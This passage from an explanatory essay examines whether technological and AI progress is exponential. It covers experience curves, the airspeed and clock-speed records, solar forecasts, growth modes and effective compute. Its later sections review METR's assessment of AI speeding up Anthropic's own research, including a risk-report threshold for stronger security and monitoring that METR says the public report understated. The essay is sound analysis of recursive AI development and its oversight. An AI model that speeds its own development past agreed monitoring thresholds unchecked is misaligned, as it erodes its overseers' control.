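where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from getting the trend slightly wrong. With five yearly changes, the typical error ten years ahead is 5 times as large as the error one year ahead, and the error twenty years ahead is 9 times as large.

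They checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, apparently because years of faster or slower progress tend to come in runs. After they allowed for this, the formula fitted well. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

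Annual cost declines ranged from about 1 per cent for carbon black, a pigment and rubber additive, to 57 per cent for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks, which made their costs harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern in advance, but suggested that investors who want faster progress may have to accept more risk.

Later tests have mostly agreed. Lafond and colleagues again found Wright's law only slightly ahead of Moore's, even though they gave it the true figures for later output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tested forecasts of wind-turbine costs based on Wright's law. The forecasts tended to be too high, but not by more than chance could explain. Versions based on local experience and on global experience both passed the test, so the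 data don't show whose experience matters.

Performance shows a similar pattern to cost. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Magee and colleagues found exponential growth in 73 measures of performance across 28 fields, including electric motors and medical scanners. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives their growth rates as 3.1 to 65 per cent a year.

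This evidence doesn't prove that making more of something makes it cheaper. Lower prices also increase sales, so causation may run the other way. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, argues that the cost reductions experience curves attribute to deployment have several causes. Different parts of the same machine may become cheaper for different reasons.

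### Technologies that drop out of the data

These studies don't show that technologies in general improve exponentially. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find suitable data, but they needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and output figures, which excluded products that failed sooner. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that much of their database comes from published experience curves, not a representative sample. Researchers are more likely to publish a curve for something that became cheaper.

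Farmer and Lafond were more explicit about how they selected technologies. They began with 66 and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including motor gasoline, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement from the whole record, which a forecaster partway through it wouldn't have had. Their results changed little when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, which shows that no small group was responsible for them. This test doesn't show how including the 13 dropped technologies would have changed the results.

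Their paper also compares how the costs of three energy sources changed. Solar modules cost the equivalent of $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a 2,330-fold fall. The price of coal moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity generally rose, by a factor of two or three, and for decades American forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three.

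A technology's cost can also fall for a while and then rise. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. Someone who fitted an exponential to those costs in 1975 would have had a long record to support it.

Once a technology has a clear exponential trend in a well-defined cost, the historical evidence supports extrapolating that trend for a few years, provided the error range widens with time. The evidence gives much less reason to expect that a new technology will have such a trend, or that a trend measured in different units will behave the same way.

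### A unit of service for AI

The Indian Express presents METR's chart as a successor to Moore's law, but a time horizon, like a chess rating, isn't an amount of service that anyone buys. It is more like the size of the largest hall a lamp can light. A lamp that lights a larger hall may be better, but we can't tell from the hall's size how much light people use or what they pay per lumen-hour.

In the successful cases, researchers had a unit of service before they drew the curve. They could price a kilowatt-hour or a lumen-hour without first judging how sophisticated the power station or lamp was. The unit was still often imperfect. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer adds to its cost, and that television sets improved greatly while the studies counted them as the same product.

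Computing is the closest precedent because computers, like AI, have many uses. Even so, Nordhaus found that computer performance doubled roughly the same number of times under different standards of performance. AI measures differ more fundamentally, since the ECI has risen steadily while time horizons have grown exponentially.

For some narrow uses of AI, choosing a unit is easy. Researchers could track the price of transcribing an hour of speech with no more than a given number of errors, or of translating a page to a standard that professional translators accept. These prices would have equal units and a true zero, and researchers could compare them with the cost of hiring people to do the same work.

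AI services are hard to combine into one measure because no single unit covers both a translated page and a mathematical proof. Economists can avoid needing one by building a price index, which weights each service by what buyers spend on it. That would be a sensible way to track the falling price of existing AI services, but it would leave out services that were previously unavailable. In 2023 no AI company could sell a proof of a research-level conjecture, so the index would have no starting price to measure the fall from.

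## How earlier exponential trends ended or were extended

A trend measured in well-defined units can run for decades and still stop. How long it lasts often depends on whether engineers have a new technology ready when the old one nears its limit.

Suppose three technologies follow logistic curves, each with a ceiling four times as high as the one before and an inflection point ten years later. The record at any time is the performance of the best technology.

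| Year | A (ceiling 100) | B (ceiling 400) | C (ceiling 1,600) | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 92 | 30 | 1 | 92 |
| 10 | 99 | 200 | 11 | 200 |
| 15 | 100 | 370 | 121 | 370 |
| 20 | 100 | 397 | 800 | 800 |
| 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,479 | 1,479 |
| 30 | 100 | 400 | 1,589 | 1,589 |

The record doubles about every five years until year 25, even though each technology comes within 1 per cent of its ceiling ten years after its inflection point. In year 15, an engineer who knew only about technology B could see that it was close to its ceiling, but would be wrong to expect the record to stall. By year 30 the record has almost stopped rising. A fourth technology following the same pattern would have brought it to 3,200, but C's curve doesn't show whether one is coming.

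Commenters on Ben Garfinkel's forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* disagree about how often growth levels off. One thinks most industries grow fast, level off and often decline. Another replies that farming, manufacturing and batteries have improved fairly continuously for decades. It is hard to tell who is right from cost records, because a product may keep getting cheaper after its makers have run out of improvements if their materials cost less.

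### The airspeed record

These are some of the official speed records for crewed aircraft, leaving out rocket planes.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 41 |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Propeller | 204 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
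| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

From 1913 to 1965 the world airspeed record doubled about every 13 years, first with propellers and then with jets. It rose by only 6 per cent over the next 11 years and has not been broken since. At the earlier rate, it would now be about 90,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

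Propellers ran into a physical limit. Their tips move faster than the aircraft, so they reach the speed of sound first, and the resulting shock waves waste much of the engine's power. In 2017 a modified fighter set a piston-engine record of 855 km/h, only 13 per cent above the 1939 record.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the jet speed record to two causes. The last type of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the economic and regulatory will to develop anything better was missing. The second cause probably matters more, because engineers could build faster aircraft. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 with an air-breathing engine. But drag and heating rise steeply with speed, and few customers would pay to fly faster.

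### Clock speed and transistor counts

Computer chips show that one trend can stop while a closely related one continues. A chip's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles a second in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz) in late 2004, so clock speed doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would have passed 500 gigahertz by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year had a top speed of 6.2 gigahertz, which it could sustain only briefly.

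Heat limited how far designers could raise a chip's clock speed. The power a chip uses rises roughly with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades, smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so designers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s, they could not lower the voltage much further because transistors would have leaked too much current even when switched off.

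Transistor counts kept rising. That Pentium 4 had about 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion, partly because it is a much larger piece of silicon. The H100 runs at just under 2 gigahertz, so a chart of clock speed would show a decline from 2004.

Designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. This speeds up work that can be divided, such as training an AI model. But if half of a program's steps have to run one after another, even unlimited parallel hardware can at most halve its running time. Whether chips "stopped improving" in 2004 therefore depends on whether improvement means higher clock speeds, more transistors or a shorter running time for a particular program.

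### The research effort behind Moore's law

The growth in transistor counts also took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom et al. found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The American Economic Association's summary, *A dearth of ideas* (2020), reports that density grew at a constant 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to sustain the trend.

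Bloom and colleagues' main point is that steady exponential growth in output can hide exponential growth in input, and that output may slow when input does. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, a simple proportional estimate is that density would now be growing at an eighteenth of 35 per cent, or about 2 per cent a year. That estimate is probably too low, because a smaller workforce would have used up the easier ideas more slowly.

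Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, responding to an earlier draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. By its count, density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its starting level. The next doubling would add 32 million times the original density, so needing 25 times as many people is hardly surprising. Measured by the density each researcher adds, productivity had risen more than a millionfold.

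Both calculations are correct, but "ideas are getting harder to find" is true only if equal percentage gains count as equal progress. Economists have a reason to count them that way because they usually study growth in percentages. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity outside chips, including in agriculture and medicine.

### Solar forecasts that kept levelling off

Forecasters can also expect a slowdown far too early. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would add less than 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels a year. According to the German broadcaster DW, the world added 98.9 GW in 2017. Total capacity reached about 400 GW, while the IEA's projection implied about 85 GW.

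The IEA repeatedly made the same kind of error in its solar projections. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* says the IEA's main scenario held yearly installations roughly constant at their current level. Each new edition updated the starting point but kept the flat trend. The 2018 edition even projected that yearly additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By 2024 the world was adding more than 400 GW a year.

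The IEA presents these projections as scenarios that assume particular government policies, not as predictions. That is a better excuse for one miss than for repeated misses in the same direction. A scholarly review of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, later reported by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, but those for renewable energy, especially solar, had been much too low. Hostility to solar power doesn't explain the whole error, since projections by Greenpeace, which favours solar, were also consistently too low, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*.

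Astral Codex Ten adds a similar example, in which the United Nations repeatedly projected that countries' falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. We can't use these cases to estimate how often forecasts of levelling off are wrong, because people collect the spectacular failures. Some such forecasts would have been right, including one made in 1965 that the airspeed record would soon level off.

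### Expecting a trend to last as long again

When nobody understands a trend, Scott Alexander assumes by default that it will last about as long again as it already has, a rule he calls Lindy's Law. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and estimates a 22 per cent chance that it will end within another two years.

To derive this figure, assume that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, so the seven years so far are more than 7/9 of its life. A random moment falls in the last 2/9 of a life 22 per cent of the time. For a trend that has lasted a years, the general formula is

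chance of ending within r more years = r / (a + r).

When r equals a, the probability is 50 per cent, so the median remaining life equals the age. In Alexander's illustration, a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago. The formula gives a chance of 60/70, or 86 per cent, that it will erupt in the next hour. If the sign instead gives 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million.

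Alexander assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond a given time falls as a power of that time. He admits he doesn't know what this means for AI. The 22 per cent figure also requires the power to be exactly 1, which makes the median remaining life seven years but the mean infinite. Alexander says the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. If this average is the mean, the power has to be 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40 per cent.

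The choice of starting date matters just as much. Counting from the release of GPT-1, which Alexander puts in 2017, gives 18 per cent, while counting from OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024 gives about 50 per cent. Nobody can tell from the data which of these is "the trend", and somebody also has to decide how much a trend must bend before it counts as having ended.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask how long a trend will last when it has become impressive or when they suspect it is ending. And the rule only applies when we have no better information. Alexander uses it mainly to put the burden of proof on people who say AI progress will stop soon. But people who expect progress to continue bear a burden too, since under the rule a seven-year-old trend has only a 41 per cent chance of lasting another ten years.

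### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes the history of the world economy as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output grows exponentially at a roughly constant rate. He fitted two versions of this model to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time, modes added together | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred fit |
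|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The first version is a sum of four exponentials, one of which seems to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. The second does without it by combining an old mode x and a new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

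If a is 1, the two modes add up. A larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson chose the parameters that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output. He found 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which also made farms more productive.

Both versions had an average error of under 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

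Growth has since been slower than the preferred version implies. Under that version, output should have doubled about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, as the industrial mode took over. According to Open Philanthropy, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

### The early data and the next mode

The doubling time for hunting and gathering rests on very little evidence. Hanson calculated it in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* from population, which grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years. That is 8.6 doublings, or one about every quarter of a million years. But any path between the two endpoints gives the same average, including long stagnation broken by a few bursts. His 1998 series has only two estimates from before 10,000 BC, and he conceded in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early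 farmers are "pretty poor".

For most of history, the output figures are population estimates, converted by assuming that consumption per person barely changed. If the population estimate for AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration after that date could disappear.

Data this poor also make it hard to rule out a rival account, in which growth sped up continuously as the economy got larger. One commenter under Garfinkel's post fitted such a model, with a growth rate proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46 per cent faster. The model gave only about a 10 per cent chance of output being as high as it actually was in 1820, and the commenter accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes. But the commenter also complained that Hanson and most others in this debate never specify how errors should behave, which is necessary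 for a rigorous comparison of how well the curves fit.

In Hanson's preferred fit, the economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. His best-known inference is that a similar jump to a possible fourth mode would cut the economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In a 2008 passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he gave a range from a week to a month.

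Two earlier jumps are a tiny sample, and their similar size may be a coincidence. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson (2000) said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The long-run growth rate has changed enormously before, which counts against treating the current rate as permanent but doesn't show that another change is due or that it would be a hundredfold one.

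### A change of rate

To enter a new growth mode, an economy would have to keep growing at a new rate. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. If it grew by 41 per cent in one year and then returned to its old rate, it would be 2.1 times its original size after ten years, compared with 1.6 times without the boom. If it grew by 41 per cent every year, it would double every two years and be 32 times its original size after ten.

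The first years of a new mode of economic growth might look ordinary. Suppose a new sector makes up 1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest doubles every 15 years. The whole economy would grow by 5.7 per cent in the first year, which could be mistaken for a normal boom, but by about 51 per cent in the eighth.

Hanson points out that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but nearly always slow down as the size of the rest limits them. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. He tentatively suggests that the spread of scientific knowledge was the fast-growing process behind the industrial growth mode. If so, that process doubled about every 15 years for more than a century before the economy as a whole grew that fast.

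## Compute, efficiency and AI's contribution to its own development

A savings account can grow exponentially if the owner leaves it alone to earn interest on its balance, or if the owner doubles the deposit each month. The balances may look alike, but in the second case the account stops growing when the deposits stop.

Two processes could drive AI progress. Developers put exponentially growing amounts of computation into training, and AI models increasingly help to develop their successors. The growth in computation needs ever larger budgets, but AI's contribution to its own development might speed up even if budgets stopped growing.

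### When feedback gives exponential growth

A simple equation describes growth that depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^φ.

A is the level of the technology, k is a positive constant and φ (phi) sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(φ−1), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(φ−1). Every case in the table starts at A = 1, with k = 0.5 per year.

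| φ | Kind of growth | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 148 |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | Infinite at year 4 |

When φ is 0.5, a higher level produces faster gains, but not fast enough to keep the doubling time constant. So even if AI helps build better AI, growth won't necessarily be exponential, let alone faster than exponential.

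In AI research, φ depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each proportional gain may take more effort than the last. If research effort grows as A^a and the effort needed for a given proportional gain grows as A^b, the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b), and φ = 1 + a − b. Growth is faster than exponential only if a is larger than b. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures for density and research productivity imply that b is about 0.2. If b were the same for AI, research effort would have to rise by only 15 per cent with each doubling of A to keep growth exponential.

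But nobody knows b for AI, and a is just as uncertain. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and a more capable model doesn't give them more chips.

A also needs a unit, because φ depends on the scale used to measure A. If an index I rises by the same amount every year, using I as A gives φ = 0, while using 2^I gives φ = 1 for the same AI models. A ratio scale reduces this problem. Squaring A still changes φ to (1 + φ)/2, but that is above 1 only if φ was already above 1.

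### Effective compute

Computation is well suited to a ratio scale because arithmetic operations can be counted. But a raw count doesn't reflect improvements in method, so researchers also use effective compute, the amount of computation an older method would need to get the same result.

If a developer uses five times as much computation as last year, and its methods now need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown 5 × 3 = 15-fold. At that rate, it doubles about every three months and grows 225-fold in two years.

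The figure of five is close to Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020. Estimates for methods vary much more, partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate holds fixed | Gain in efficiency per year | Effective compute per year, with 5 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of language models | About 3 times | 15 times |
| Score on a combined capability index | About 6 times | 30 times |
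| An earlier frontier score that later models catch up with | 16 to 60 times | 80 to 300 times |

The first estimate comes from work by Epoch researchers on language models built between 2012 and 2023, the second from Ho and colleagues' index, and the third from a 2025 essay by Aaron Scher. Catching up to a capability can take much less computation than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers without counting the computation that went into the large one. The range of 80 to 300 in the last row therefore probably overstates growth at the frontier.

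Unlike the indexes, effective compute doesn't depend on how a benchmark's scores are spaced. To calculate it, we only need to know when two models perform equally well, so any monotonic transformation of the scores leaves the result unchanged. Effective compute also has a true zero and no ceiling.

Effective compute is not a fully stable unit, because an improvement can save more computation at one scale than at another. For example, an old method might need 2.5 times as much computation as a new one to match a small model, but 6 times as much to match a large one. If the old method could never match the large model, that model's effective compute would be infinite. Effective compute also depends on the task, since a method that greatly improves performance in mathematics may do little for translation.

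Effective compute also has no fixed relation to consequences. It measures how much compute went into a model, adjusted for how efficiently that compute was used. Even if effective compute grows exponentially, what users get out of it may not.

### Steady scores from exponential inputs

The best reasoning models have gained about 14 ECI points a year. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year over the same period, each tenfold increase corresponded to a gain of about 12 points.

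The first 12 points on the index took ten units of effective compute, the next 12 took a hundred, and the next 12 took a thousand, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. This is a problem for anyone who pays for the computation, whatever the index means.

The same results can equally be read as steady progress, because each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Chess engines gain from computing power in the same way, and they are still considered to be improving. Both readings use the same data and costs, but they differ on whether output is better measured in points or odds. More data on computation can't settle that question.

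Both readings imply that progress slows if inputs grow more slowly. The next table keeps the rate of 12 points per tenfold increase.

| Computation per year | Better methods per year | Effective compute per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 14 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 9 |
| No growth | 3 times | 3 times | 6 |
| No growth | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2 |

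The last row allows for the possibility that researchers find better methods more slowly when they can't run larger experiments. The result also depends on the efficiency estimate, and estimates vary widely. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same record implies that progress would continue at about 7 points a year with no growth in computation, provided the search for methods didn't slow.

Spending will have to grow more slowly at some point. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, fivefold annual growth in training computation requires spending about 3.6 times as much on the largest training run each year. If that run costs $1 billion today, its equivalent would cost about $13 billion in two years and over $160 billion in four.

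Shifting computation from one use to another can also cause a temporary burst of growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's faster trend, predicts that horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending on computation. Suppose reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers, starts with 1 per cent of a training budget that grows fivefold a year. If its share rises to 10 per cent and then to nearly all of the budget, its computation grows about 50-fold a year for two years. After that it can grow only as fast as the budget. This growth would speed up and then slow down even if AI did nothing to accelerate AI research.

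### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

To detect feedback, researchers need to know what happens inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

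METR had previously thought it unlikely that progress would speed up markedly. Progress depends on growth in computation, and further gains get harder to find, so a company would need a very large increase in some other input to move much faster.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR estimated the speed-up on well-specified tasks at around 2 times, and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

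A ratio of slopes is meaningful on an interval scale, but it is subject to all the doubts about the ECI's link function and changing tests.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are compared. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't test those models.

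Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative methods gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, making its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

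### How METR arrived at 80 per cent

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. AI would have added about 0.24 if the pace rose only to 1.3, and 1.6 if it rose to 3.

The 80 per cent is a judgement based largely on ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that Anthropic's training computation did not start growing faster, so more computation can't explain the change in slope. Rodriguez, the host of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the study, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR itself thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

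The slope changed at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with AI having contributed to the change. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their work considerably, mostly by assisting them rather than by doing research on its own. One described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

Such impressions need heavy discounting. In informal polls, staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the average from a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. If AI makes a researcher 12 times faster at tasks that used to take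 half her time and doesn't affect the rest, her total speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8.

METR had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a February risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In another survey, in March, 130 employees reported a median productivity boost of 4 times from Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, including in meetings. According to the post, a true fourfold speed-up is very unlikely.

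Code volume is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output must still have more than doubled.

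If we assume that research output is (code)^s × (everything else)^(1−s), where s is the importance of code, then eight times the code gives 8^s times the output when everything else stays the same. That is 2 times the output when s is a third and 2.8 times when s is a half. The calculation fails if engineers now produce code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

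### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the full version ran to about 100 pages. METR was allowed to disclose that its conclusions depended on the removed material.

Readers can therefore see the broad argument for 80 per cent, but they can't check how quickly Anthropic's methods became more efficient, which results its researchers credit to AI, or how METR ruled out a shortage of computation for experiments. Without the efficiency figures, outsiders can't estimate φ or tell whether it is above 1. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

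Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and give others a roadmap for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

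The secrecy is also a problem for Anthropic, because the company had planned to strengthen security and monitoring at a threshold of two years' progress in one year. Its August risk report put the speed-up below twofold, and in September the company still reported no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

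The disagreement over the number is small. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private data, and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2. She adds that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing has since said the company has crossed the threshold, given its current pace and what it expects of its next models. Both verdicts come from much the same data, so Anthropic's change of position adds little independent support for METR's estimate.

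### One jump or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently, and Rodriguez calls his reading the strongest objection she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast.

For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the line may have become 1.9 times as steep. In that case, the index would rise by another 19 points next year. Or the larger run may have added 5 points once, with the other 14 coming from a line 1.4 times as steep. The index would then rise by 14 points next year, unless Anthropic makes another unusually large jump in computation.

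Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the same possibility before METR's study came out. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

METR's finding about computation doesn't fully answer the objection, because training computation could follow its old trend over several years even if one model used more than the trend would predict. The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single jump, because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. But there are only three such models, so small errors in their scores could change the slope considerably.

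The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had left in. That is a fair defence of METR, but accepting it means trusting evidence that readers can't see over Ord's public objection. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check part of the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

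METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the effects of AI outside the tests. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI is now solving famous open problems.

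The forecasters who changed their minds had reason to do so. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and even Ord's figure of 1.4 is above that range. Greenblatt's revised view, that superintelligence could arrive within one to two years, also requires the speed-up to keep growing.

### Why a doubled slope is not proof of exponential growth

A line that becomes twice as steep is still a line. For the yearly gains to grow exponentially, they would have to keep multiplying.

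| Year | Points gained if the pace doubles once | Points gained if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 |

METR has roughly what the first two rows of the table list. The left-hand column would follow if AI gave researchers a lasting but fixed boost, as a faster compiler might. The right-hand column would require each new generation of AI to speed up research further. METR found no clear evidence that a bottleneck in computation, data or methods would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times. The lack of a known obstacle makes the right-hand column possible, but isn't enough reason to assume it.

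Whether Anthropic's progress is exponential again depends on the unit. It was exponential in odds of success even before October 2025, and the doubling time has since roughly halved. The same progress was linear in index points both before and after that date, but faster after it.

Data from more models will show whether the slope keeps rising, but not whether AI is the cause. Testing that would take an experiment in which randomly chosen researchers work with the latest AI and others work without it. METR has run a related experiment with software developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Its second study, which began in August 2025, paid 57 developers $50 an hour and asked them to list their tasks in advance. METR (2026) reported that the developers and tasks missing from the study could be the ones where AI helps most, which would make the measured speed-up too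 low. A company could partly avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for a few months, if it were willing to let those teams fall behind.

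## Prices, revenue and completed work

Money avoids several of the problems with the other axes. It has a true zero, dollars are equal units once adjusted for inflation, and revenue has no fixed ceiling, so it is clear what it means for a company's revenue to double. Buyers also put dollar values on services that testers can't compare on one scale. A company that pays $500 for a translation and $500 for a mathematical proof presumably values each at $500 or more.

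Money can be used to measure the price of an AI service, the seller's revenue, or the work the buyer completes with it, and these can move in different directions. The use of light, for example, grew so much faster than spending on it that a chart of lighting companies' revenue would have shown almost none of the gain.

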